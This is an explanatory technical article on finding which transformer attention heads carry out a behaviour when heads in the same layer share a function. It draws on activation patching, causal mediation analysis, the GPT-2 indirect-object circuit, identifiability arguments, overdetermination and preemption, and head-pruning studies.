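# Finding which attention heads perform a behaviour when several heads in a layer share the function

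## Attention heads, circuits and causal mediation analysis

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, that moves information between positions in a text. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and larger models have many more heads in total. OpenAI's GPT-2 small, released in 2019, has 144 across 12 layers, while GPT-2 XL, the largest version, has 1,200. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the field that studies a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers in this field often want to know which heads carry out a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. They usually change one head and see how the output changes. This works poorly when several heads in a layer do the same job,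 because the output may stay almost the same whichever single head they change.

### The residual stream and the sum over heads

A language model receives a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms of the residual stream. At each token position, the residual stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers have added to it so far. Each attention layer reads the stream and adds its result, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately, does the same. An unembedding matrix converts the final state of the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and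 a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

Each head in an attention layer does its work in three steps. It multiplies the vector at every position by a value matrix $W_V$. It then mixes the resulting vectors across positions, using weights that researchers call the attention pattern, $A$: row $i$ of this matrix holds the share that position $i$ takes from itself and from each earlier position. Finally it multiplies the mixture by an output matrix $W_O$, which brings it back to the width of the residual stream. With $X$ for the residual stream that the layer reads, one row per token, the output of head $h$ is

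$$\text{head}_h(X) = A_h \, X \, W_{V,h} \, W_{O,h}$$

The head output is this vector multiplied by the output matrix. The attention pattern depends on $X$, since the head computes it by comparing a "query" vector at one position with "key" vectors at the others. The pattern determines which positions the information comes from, and the head transforms that information using the product of the value and output matrices.

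Textbooks usually present the layer differently. In the standard form, which Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give in their review, the layer places the results of all heads next to each other in one long vector and multiplies that vector by a single large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that the two forms are the same. Write $R_h = A_h X W_{V,h}$ for the result of head $h$ before the output matrix, and cut the large matrix into one block per head. Then, leaving bias terms aside,

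$$[R_1, R_2, \ldots, R_H] \begin{bmatrix} W_{O,1} \\ W_{O,2} \\ \vdots \\ W_{O,H} \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} R_h W_{O,h} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} A_h \, X \, W_{V,h} \, W_{O,h}$$

The output of an attention layer is the sum of its heads' outputs. All heads in the layer take the same input $X$, and none receives input from another head in that layer. Overwriting one head's output therefore leaves the other heads in the layer unchanged, and only the following MLP and later layers can be affected by the change. Kadem and Zheng say this modular structure makes systematic causal analysis of heads possible.

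The outputs of two heads add up exactly in the residual stream, but their effects on the model's final prediction may not add up, because later attention patterns, MLPs and the normalisation steps between layers are nonlinear.

### Indirect object identification

In this research, a behaviour is a regularity in a model's output over some class of prompts. The running example is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, and John, whose name occurs twice, is the subject. A model can solve the task by finding all the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

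Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates and a list of 100 first names, each a single token long so that positions line up across prompts. For each behaviour prompt they also made a counterfactual prompt by replacing the original names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Peter went to the store, David gave a drink to". The grammar is unchanged, but no name occurs twice, so no single answer is right. The two prompts differ in exactly the information the model needs for the task.

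To measure the behaviour, one needs a number. Wang and colleagues mainly use the logit difference:

$$\text{logit difference} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

Because of softmax, the logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities. Anything that makes names in general more likely raises both logits equally and cancels out, so the difference measures only the model's preference for one name over the other. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56, or typical odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

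The same model scores differently on other measures. Wang and colleagues found that it ranked the indirect object above the subject in 99.3% of prompts but gave the indirect object a mean probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses IOI because the model gets some prompts right and others wrong, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. This is probably lower than 99.3% because a right answer there has to beat the whole vocabulary and not just the other name, although the prompts may also differ. A claim that a head "matters for IOI" is therefore specific to the measure and the set of prompts used.

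### Circuits, ablation and activation patching

Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads, and whose edges are the connections through which one component influences another. A circuit is a part of this graph that is said to carry out the behaviour. To test this, they disable every node outside the circuit, run what remains, and compare its logit difference with that of the full model.

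Disabling a component this way is called ablation, or a knockout. Leaving a head out of the sum sets its output to zero, but later layers may depend on its usual average output. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts, in their case the prompts with three unrelated names. The average keeps what these prompts have in common, such as the fact that the head writes a name, and removes the identity of the name. The choice of replacement value can change the result considerably.

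Activation patching takes the replacement value from a single other prompt. In outline:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and record the output of the head in question.
2. Run the model on the behaviour prompt, but overwrite that head output with the recorded one.
3. Let all later layers compute as usual, and compare the logit difference with that of the untouched run.

This removal test takes away what the head contributes to distinguishing the two prompts. The restoration test instead runs the counterfactual prompt, puts back the head's output from the behaviour prompt, and measures how much of the behaviour returns. Both tests work equally well on a set of heads or a whole attention layer.

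### Total, direct and indirect effects

Activation patching is a special case of causal mediation analysis, a method that epidemiologists and statisticians developed long before transformers. It separates the part of a cause's effect that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, from the part that does not. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates the problem with a drug that gives patients a headache. They take aspirin for it, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. A trial that compares treated with untreated patients measures the drug's direct effect and the effect of the aspirin together. In a transformer, the prompt corresponds to the drug, the output measure to the patient's recovery, and the mediator, which can be a head, a set of heads or an attention layer, to the aspirin.

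Let $Y(x)$ be the output measure on prompt $x$, and $Z(x)$ the value that the mediator takes on that prompt. Let $Y(x, z)$ be the output measure when the model runs on $x$ while the experimenter holds the mediator at $z$. For a change from prompt $x$ to prompt $x'$, the effects are:

- Total effect: $TE = Y(x') - Y(x)$. The whole input changes.
- Natural direct effect: $NDE = Y(x', Z(x)) - Y(x)$. The input changes, but the mediator keeps its old value.
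- Natural indirect effect: $NIE = Y(x, Z(x')) - Y(x)$. The input stays as it was, and only the mediator takes the value that it would have under the other input.

One averages each difference over a set of prompts. "Natural" means the mediator takes a value it would reach by itself under one of the two inputs. Pearl contrasts this with the controlled direct effect, where the experimenter sets the mediator to the same chosen value for everyone.

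The removal test measures a head's natural indirect effect when $x$ is the behaviour prompt and $x'$ is the counterfactual prompt. The restoration test measures the natural indirect effect with the two prompts swapped.

It would be convenient if the direct and indirect effects always added up to the total, but they need not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing. With the drug this patient recovers and without it he does not, so the total effect is 1. The natural direct effect is 0, because the drug without aspirin fails. The natural indirect effect is 0 as well, because aspirin without the drug fails. What Pearl proves for the general case is

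$$TE(x \to x') = NIE(x \to x') - NDE(x' \to x)$$

where the second term belongs to the reverse change. For the patient, going from treated to untreated while still taking aspirin has a direct effect of −1, and 0 − (−1) gives the total of 1. Only when the system is linear is the reverse effect always the same size with the opposite sign, and then the simple sum holds.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied these definitions to language models, with gender bias as their case. Their worked example compares "The nurse said that" with "The man said that". The output measure is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she":

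| Prompt | "he" | "she" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | about 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | about 13.1 |

The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is about 13 when measured as a plain difference. Because the ratios vary greatly between sentences, Vig and colleagues divide this difference by the starting value, which gives 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. This number is large in large part because the denominator is small. On the logarithmic scale used by the logit difference, the same change is about 4.5.

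To measure an indirect effect, they run "The nurse said that" with one internal component set to its value on "The man said that". To measure the direct effect, they run "The man said that" with the component held at its value on "The nurse said that". In their data, the total effect was close to the sum of the two, which they call surprising for a nonlinear model.

The components in the nurse example are individual neurons. To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and changed "she" to "he". They replaced the heads' attention weights, not their full output. This changes which positions a head takes information from but not the value vectors at those positions, so the results are not directly comparable with those from patching a head's output.

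### Why a network is easier to test than a patient

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, had already described the difficulty of separating the two kinds of effect in medicine. They showed that randomising the treatment is not enough without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial, where each patient receives both treatments in turn. They also introduced what is now called the natural direct effect. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, use its older name, the pure direct effect, and explain it as the effect a treatment would have had if its influence on the mediator had been blocked. Pearl (2001) gave the natural direct and indirect effects a general definition that also covers nonlinear systems.

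In medicine, the mixed quantity $Y(x, Z(x'))$ is hard to measure. A doctor would have to withhold the drug from a patient and give exactly the amount of aspirin that the patient would have taken with the drug. The doctor can only learn that amount by giving the patient the drug, and then the patient is no longer untreated. A crossover trial reveals the amount, but it doesn't produce the mixed condition unless someone also controls the aspirin. The patient may also have changed between the first and second rounds.

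These problems don't arise in experiments on a language model. The same network can process both prompts, in any order and any number of times, and the first run does not affect the second. The experimenter can read the value of any head in one run and write it into another. Vig and colleagues point out that the model will produce an output under any conceivable intervention. The experimenter can therefore calculate the natural effects for a given pair of prompts, whereas medical researchers have to estimate them under assumptions. Statistical uncertainty arises only in generalising from the tested prompts to others.

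### Direct contribution and "direct effect"

The word "direct" has a second use in interpretability research, and the two are easy to confuse. A head can influence the answer in several ways. Its output stays in the residual stream up to the last layer, where the unembedding matrix converts it into logits along with everything else. This is the head's direct contribution. For IOI it is, apart from the final normalisation,

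$$\text{direct contribution} = \text{head}_h(X)_{\text{END}} \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})$$

where END is the last position of the prompt and $u$ is the column of the unembedding matrix that belongs to a name. Later heads and MLPs also read what the head has written, and they may alter their own outputs in response. The total influence of the head includes these reactions too, and activation patching measures it because the later layers compute afresh.

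Wang and colleagues measure a head's "direct effect" by replacing its output with its counterfactual value and letting the change reach the logits only along paths that avoid all other attention heads. This quantity is slightly broader than the direct contribution because later MLPs may still respond to the change.

When the head is the mediator, Pearl's natural direct effect is the part of the prompt's influence that does not go through the head. The natural indirect effect includes everything the head does, including its direct contribution to the logits. A head that writes the answer straight into the output can therefore have a large "direct effect" in Wang and colleagues' sense while the natural direct effect around it is small.

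### The heads of the IOI circuit

With these tools Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, starting with heads that had a strong direct effect on the logit difference. They found only a few, all in the last layers. Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused a large drop in the logit difference (the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero). These heads, called name movers, write the answer. At the end of the prompt they attend mainly to the indirect object, with an average attention weight of 0.59, and copy the name they attend to. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues applied each head's value and output matrices to name tokens. For all three heads, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

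They then asked which earlier heads steer the attention of the name movers, which heads supply those in turn, and so on back to the start. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Function in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Pass information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
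| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the attention of the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Write against the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are disabled |

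A head's direct effect on the logits is a poor guide to its total influence. The S-inhibition heads, for example, do not have a large direct effect, but replacing their output to the name movers significantly lowers the logit difference. The purpose of the negative name movers is less clear. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit the penalty for mistakes during training.

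The circuit reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference when run without the other heads. It covers only attention heads, because Wang and colleagues left the MLPs in place. When they did disable all MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

Heads with related functions often share a layer in this circuit. Two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, are in layer 9, where they read the same residual stream and add the same kind of information to it. Layer 9 also contains two backup name movers. In layer 10, six of the twelve heads belong to the circuit: one name mover, one negative name mover and four backup name movers.

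## Why heads with the same function are hard to tell apart

In the IOI circuit, the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 perform the same function in the same layer. The question of how much each head contributes may not have a unique answer. Researchers call this a problem of identifiability. Something is identifiable if the stated evidence and criteria leave only one possibility. Different fields have different evidence in mind, so the term covers several problems.

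### Three meanings of identifiability

In statistics and epidemiology, the data may not determine the size of a causal effect, a difficulty Robins and Greenland described for medicine. This problem does not arise in a language model, because the experimenter can run a chosen replacement on a chosen prompt and measure its effect. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) uses this point to defend counterfactual methods, which define a cause by what would have happened without it. Mueller notes that many rival theories of causation exist because counterfactuals are hard to obtain in settings such as clinical trials.

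Two networks can have different weights and still give the same output for every input. In that case, you can't tell from the function they compute alone which head does what.

In interpretability, the criteria for a good explanation often do not single out one set of heads. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports several circuits that replicate the same behaviour in networks small enough to list every candidate.

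The weight problem involves comparing different networks that compute the same function, while the explanation problem involves comparing different descriptions of one network. Heads that share a function complicate both comparisons.

### Two heads with the same attention pattern

Take two heads in one layer and suppose that their attention patterns are equal on every input, so that $A_1 = A_2 = A$. Their joint contribution to the residual stream is

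$$A X W_{V,1} W_{O,1} + A X W_{V,2} W_{O,2} = A X \left( W_{V,1} W_{O,1} + W_{V,2} W_{O,2} \right)$$

Only the sum of the two value-output products matters for the layer's output. To see how much freedom this leaves, place the value matrices side by side and the output matrices on top of each other. Any invertible matrix $M$ can then go between them, followed by its inverse:

$$W_{V,1} W_{O,1} + W_{V,2} W_{O,2} = [W_{V,1}, W_{V,2}] \begin{bmatrix} W_{O,1} \\ W_{O,2} \end{bmatrix} = \Big( [W_{V,1}, W_{V,2}] \, M \Big) \left( M^{-1} \begin{bmatrix} W_{O,1} \\ W_{O,2} \end{bmatrix} \right)$$

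Splitting each of the two new matrices in half gives each head a new value matrix and a new output matrix. In GPT-2 small, where a head's value vectors have 64 entries, $M$ can be any invertible 128 × 128 matrix. If $M$ consists of two 64 × 64 blocks on its diagonal, it changes only the coordinates that each head uses internally, and both heads' outputs stay the same. If $M$ also has nonzero entries outside those blocks, it generally moves part of the computation from one head to the other.

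The smallest example has a single number for each matrix. Let $AX = 1$, let both value weights be 1 and let both output weights be 1. Now choose

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -4 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad M^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

| | Value weights | Output weights | Head 1 writes | Head 2 writes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
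| After re-splitting | 1, −3 | 5, 1 | 5 | −3 | 2 |

These two networks produce the same output for every input, but they respond differently to experiments on single heads. Setting the output of head 2 to zero lowers the total from 2 to 1 in the original network and raises it from 2 to 5 in the other. A researcher would conclude that the heads contribute equally in the original network and that head 2 works against the behaviour in the other.

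Both conclusions would be correct for the network concerned, because its weights are fixed after training and anyone can measure each head's output and the effect of removing that head. But these measurements describe how one network splits the function among its heads. By the re-splitting argument, another network could compute the same function with a different split.

Training gives only limited reason to expect one division over another, because the training objective depends on the model's predictions, which depend on the sum of the heads' outputs. Many training procedures also penalise large weights, which would favour the original network in the example because its squared weights add up to 4, compared with 36 after re-splitting. But if $M$ is a rotation, the squared weights still add up to 4, so the penalty is the same for every such division, and the two heads can write any pair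 of non-negative numbers that add up to 2, such as 1.9 and 0.1.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examines this freedom in transformers trained on artificial sequences, where theory specifies the computation the model has to learn. Predicting these sequences well requires several independent updates. Training constrained only the heads' combined contribution to each update. Some heads specialised in one update, some shared an update with other heads, and some contributed to several. How the updates were divided depended on the data, the number of heads and the course of training.

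*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) provides weaker evidence from a language model. It splits the weight matrices of attention layers into simpler parts and finds that most parts of the query and key matrices have nonzero weights in every head. The paper treats this as only weak evidence that the heads compute something jointly, since a nonzero weight may have little effect. If the finding holds up, a single head may not be the natural unit for describing some computations.

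### When the patterns differ

Exact re-splitting requires the heads' attention patterns to be equal. A head's pattern comes from its query-key product, $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, which determines how strongly each position attends to each other one. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves that heads with different query-key products cannot cancel each other. If the products are pairwise distinct and the heads' outputs sum to zero for every input sequence of every length, then every head's value-output product must be zero.

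One can use this to compare two layers that compute the same function, because their difference is zero on every input. Suppose that, within each layer, the query-key products are all distinct and the matrices have full rank. A head whose query-key product occurs in only one of the layers would then need a value-output product of zero, which the rank condition excludes. Every head therefore has a partner in the other layer with the same query-key and value-output products. The two layers can differ only in the order of their heads and in each head's internal coordinates, neither of which affects how the function is divided among the heads.

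Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) note in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that these conditions hold for all but a negligible part of the space of possible weights. They also extend the analysis to rotary position encodings, a common technique that rotates query and key vectors according to their position in the text. These encodings greatly restrict the changes of coordinates allowed for the query and key matrices, but don't restrict those allowed for the value and output matrices within each head.

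It would be wrong to conclude that the problem disappears in practice. Two heads may have different patterns that are nearly equal on the inputs of interest. Suppose one adds a matrix $\Delta$ to the value-output product of head 1 and subtracts it from that of head 2. The layer's output then changes by

$$(A_1 - A_2) \, X \, \Delta$$

This difference is small whenever the attention patterns are close. In the scalar example, if head 1 gives the relevant position a weight of 1.00 and head 2 gives it 0.98, the original network writes 1 + 0.98 = 1.98 and the re-split network writes 5 − 2.94 = 2.06. The totals differ by only 0.08, even though head 1's contribution has changed by 4. In principle the layer's function determines how much each head contributes, but recovering this from the layer's output would require very precise measurements.

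Heads can also be hard to tell apart because the test prompts are too similar. The theorem assumes equality on all possible sequences, whereas Wang and colleagues built their IOI prompts from 15 templates. Two heads can attend to the same position on every prompt in such a set and behave differently on other text. Mueller gives an example of two neurons, one that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms, which both help to predict the names of countries. They may have almost the same effect on a narrow set of questions, but more varied prompts could separate them.

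Many current models save memory by letting a group of heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, while each head keeps its own query and output matrices. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, determine how the weights in this design can change without changing the function. Near weights that satisfy the conditions above, there is one free change of coordinates for the keys and one for the values, and each must apply to all heads in the group. Sharing therefore reduces the freedom in the weights, and the head outputs again stay the same.

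Heads that share keys can still have different patterns because their queries differ. If two heads in a group had equal patterns, their joint contribution would be $A X W_V (W_{O,1} + W_{O,2})$, so only the sum of their output matrices would matter. For example, with a shared value weight of 1, output weights of 1 and 1 give the same total as 5 and −3.

### Attention weights within a single head

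In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) asked whether a head's output on a given input determines its attention weights, which is a separate question from how to tell heads apart. The output may not determine the weights, because if two tokens have the same value vector, the head can shift attention from one to the other without changing its output.

In general, a head's output is $AT$, where $A$ is the attention pattern and $T = X W_V W_O$ has one row per token. The rank of $T$ cannot exceed the head dimension, which is 64 in BERT. If a text has more than 64 tokens, some rows of $T$ are linear combinations of others, so there are nonzero matrices $\tilde{A}$ with $\tilde{A}T = 0$. The pattern $A + \tilde{A}$ then gives the same output as $A$.

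The new weights must still be probabilities, so each row must sum to 1. This removes at most one more degree of freedom, leaving at least $n - 65$ for a text of $n$ tokens. Softmax makes all the original weights positive, so a small enough change keeps them positive. A text of more than 65 tokens therefore has infinitely many valid patterns with the same output.

Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting the part of the attention pattern that has no influence on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, heads appear to attend strongly to the token that separates sentences, but this peak disappears in the effective attention. A researcher who inferred these heads' function from their raw attention patterns could easily be misled.

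The result does not show which of several heads performs a behaviour. It concerns changes to one head's attention pattern with the values fixed, whereas the re-splitting argument changes the values and outputs of two heads with their patterns fixed. The result also leaves no freedom to change the pattern when a text has fewer tokens than the head dimension. The IOI prompt about Mary and John has about 14 tokens, and GPT-2 small's head dimension is 64.

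### Two heads and three readouts

Even with fixed weights and known head outputs, it can be unclear which heads explain a behaviour. Suppose heads A and B are in the same layer. Each writes 1 on the behaviour prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. Let the readout be everything after this layer that converts their sum into the output measure. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three kinds of connection, named after logic gates. The simplest versions for two heads are:

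| Readout | Both heads intact | One head removed | Both heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B (ADDER) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| min(1, A + B) (OR) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| max(0, A + B − 1) (AND) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The head outputs are the same in every row, so you cannot tell which case applies by inspecting the heads alone. With the additive readout, removing either head reduces the behaviour by 1, and removing both reduces it by 2. With the OR readout, removing either head has no effect, but removing both destroys the behaviour. With the AND readout, removing either head causes the full loss of 1, so adding the two single effects would count the same loss twice. The interaction, here the joint loss minus the sum of the single losses, is 0, 1 and −1 respectively. Putting one head back into the counterfactual run gives 1, 1 and 0.

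A transformer can easily produce such readouts. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) builds the OR case from a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, using the fact that $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - A - B)$ equals $\min(1, A + B)$. The paper puts this function into a toy model with one layer and two heads and tests three search methods on it. One method removes components in turn and keeps those whose removal changes the output. It discards the first head, because the second still suffices, and then keeps the second, so the order of the search decides which head ends up in the circuit. A gradient-based method finds neither head, because the readout is flat at $A + B = 2$ and a small change in either head has no effect. The third method finds one head and several irrelevant components.

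These failures are due partly to the methods and partly to the criterion used to choose a circuit. Chen and colleagues distinguish faithfulness, which means that a circuit reproduces the behaviour on its own, from completeness, which they measure by how badly the model performs without the circuit. For the OR readout, the smallest faithful circuit contains either A or B, with no preference between them, while the smallest complete circuit contains both. For the AND readout, a faithful circuit needs both heads, but the smallest complete circuit contains only one, because removing either head stops the behaviour. Whether the explanation is unique therefore depends on the criterion as well as the network.

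### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers and legal theorists studied the OR case long before anyone applied it to neural networks. They usually start with the but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The removal test applies this idea to a head. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) illustrates the but-for test's weakness with a poisoning in which Jane and Julie each give Bob a lethal dose. Neither dose was necessary, so neither woman passes the test, although both clearly contributed to his death. If each had given half a lethal dose, both would pass, because both halves would have been needed to kill him.

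Dyrkolbotn also describes a case in between, where Jane gives half a dose and Julie gives a whole one. If Julie's alternative is to give nothing, Bob survives and her action passes the test. If her only alternative is to give half a dose, the two halves still kill him and her action fails. The result of a removal test on a head likewise depends on what replaces the head's output. A replacement value that keeps part of what the head normally writes may leave enough for the behaviour to continue.

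Mueller brings these ideas to interpretability with an example of overdetermination, in which several causes act at once and each would suffice alone. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken. Testing the throws one at a time would therefore lead to the absurd result that neither broke the bottle.

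If Suzy's rock instead arrives first, it breaks the bottle, and Billy's rock flies through the space where the bottle had been. Suzy's throw is the cause, and it prevents Billy's from having any effect. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. This is called preemption. Mueller's example of it in neural networks is backup heads, which contribute little until other heads are removed.

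Preemption and overdetermination call for different searches. Mueller argues that in preemption, one can find the active head by ordinary removal, remove it, and then look for heads that have become important. If the backup is perfect, removing the active head leaves the final output unchanged, so the first step works only if the backup is incomplete or if one measures the head's direct effect on the logits, as Wang and colleagues did when they found the name movers. In overdetermination, every head looks unimportant when tested alone, so a researcher may have to test sets of heads without knowing where to begin.

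### Heads in the same layer cannot react to each other

The structure of the transformer limits where preemption can occur. Heads in the same layer do not receive input from each other, so removing head A does not change the output of head B in that layer. The layer's output loses only the vector that A would have added, and removing both heads changes it by the sum of their separate effects.

Within a single pass through the model, any compensation for the loss of A must happen after the attention layer, in an MLP, a later attention layer or a normalisation step. The OR readout in the two-head example represents this later processing. When a model generates several tokens, however, removing a head may change the first new token, and all heads then receive different text in the next pass.

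In the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues list heads 9.0 and 9.7 among the backup name movers, while the three name movers are in layers 9 and 10. Disabling the name movers cannot change what 9.0 and 9.7 write, because no name mover is in an earlier layer. Any increase in the effect of these two heads must therefore arise later in the network. The final normalisation could contribute, since it rescales the residual stream by its overall size, so removing large vectors increases the effect of those that remain. A backup head in layer 11 can also attend to different positions, because it reads a residual stream that lacks the name movers' outputs.

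### Does overdetermination occur in language models?

Mueller cautions that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model, although researchers had found preemption in language models and shown that redundancy is common. When several components have the same effect, he writes, their contributions usually add up. Testing components one at a time will then detect each one's share.

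The effect of removing a redundant head depends heavily on how the output is measured. A related objection to the rock-thrower example is that a bottle is either broken or whole, while a network's output varies continuously, so removing a redundant head should still shift it a little. Suppose two heads each add 4 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and nothing else favours either name. The logit difference is 8 with both heads, 4 with one and 0 with neither, so the heads' effects are additive. Mary's share of the probability that goes to the two names is 99.97% with both heads, 98.2% with one and 50% with neither, so removing one head barely changes it.

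*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports the same contrast in models that answer questions about images. When an image conflicts with what the model has learned about the world, some heads promote the learned answer. The paper identifies 21 such heads in Qwen-VL 7B. In 85.5% of the examples where removing all 21 changed the model's answer, no single removal changed it. Single removals still lowered the learned answer's margin by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so much of what looks like redundancy in the answers is a sum of small contributions. In PaliGemma 3B, the share of answers unchanged by any single removal was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

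Mueller accepts that continuous measures make partial causes easier to detect but denies that they remove the problem. A later component may respond strongly to the first head and hardly at all to the second, because its response levels off like a logistic curve near its upper limit. Each head's individual effect is then above zero but very small. A better output measure cannot always correct this, because the levelling off happens inside the network. Researchers also tend to keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold, which turns a continuous result back into a binary one.

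Mueller argues that the components missed by searching one head at a time may not be random. If networks encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the search will consistently miss the more redundant kinds. This would weaken the case for accepting a few omissions to avoid searching so many combinations.

Later evidence suggests that connections resembling OR gates do occur. Chen and colleagues ran searches based on removal and on restoration for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, and labelled a connection OR if only the restoration search kept it. Removing one OR connection into a component had little effect on the model's output, but the label already largely implies this. Their comparison with the known IOI circuit is more informative. The OR connections into a component came almost exclusively from components with the same function, whereas AND connections typically came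 from components with different functions. The labels still depend on a cut-off for what counts as an effect, so some of the OR connections may instead make small additive contributions.

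## Redundant heads in trained models

The OR connections that Chen and colleagues found are one sign of redundancy among heads. Other experiments on trained transformers have found it in several forms, which differ in what happens when an experimenter removes the heads:

| Arrangement | One head removed | All of them removed |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that add up | The behaviour loses that head's share | The loss is the sum of the shares |
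| Heads that each suffice | Little or no loss | The behaviour disappears |
| A main head with backups in later layers | Little loss, because the backups write more | The loss exceeds the sum of the single losses |
| Heads that push against the answer | The behaviour becomes stronger | The behaviour becomes stronger still |

Removing a head can have little effect on the model's output, either because each of the other heads is sufficient on its own or because backup heads compensate for the loss. To distinguish these cases, we also have to check whether the remaining heads' own outputs change after the removal.

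### Head pruning

Early evidence of redundancy came from pruning, or cutting parts out of a trained network to make it smaller. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) switched off heads in two models by setting the heads' outputs to zero. One model translates English into French and has six layers of 16 heads for each of its three types of attention. The other is BERT, with 12 layers of 12 heads, trained further to judge how the meaning of one sentence bears on another.

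With all its heads intact, the translation model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with a human one. When heads were removed one at a time from the encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence, only 8 of 96 removals changed the score by a statistically significant amount, and four of those eight raised it. The most damaging removal lowered it by 0.53 points.

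Michel and colleagues then kept only the best head in a layer and removed all the others, and most layers still worked. When they chose the head on one dataset and tested it on another, half of the translation model's layers and all of BERT's showed no significant loss. The clearest exception was the translation model's last encoder-decoder attention layer, where keeping a single head lowered the score by more than 13 points.

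These results do not show that most heads do nothing, because each test removes one head while all the others still work. To test removing many heads together, Michel and colleagues ranked all heads by how strongly the model's loss responds to a small change in each head's strength, then removed them starting with the lowest-ranked. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeable harm. Performance dropped sharply when they removed more, even though many of those heads could be removed individually with little effect.

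The one-head-per-layer result is equally consistent with a layer in which any single head is enough and a layer that the task barely needs. The test cannot distinguish these cases because it always leaves one head in place.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed a much larger share of heads: 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian translation model, for a loss of only 0.15 BLEU. They gave each head a random gate that could switch it off, and added a penalty that pushed the model to use fewer heads. Heads with a specialised role, often a recognisable linguistic one, were removed last. Kadem and Zheng point out that this method learns which heads matter during training, whereas Michel and colleagues tested a finished model. The remaining heads can therefore adjust as others are removed. The result shows that a model can learn to translate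 nearly as well with ten encoder heads, but it doesn't show how the original 48 divided the work.

Some redundancy develops during training. Michel and colleagues removed heads from a smaller German–English model at different points in its training. In the first two epochs (passes through the training data), performance fell in proportion to the share of heads they removed. From the tenth epoch onwards, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the score.

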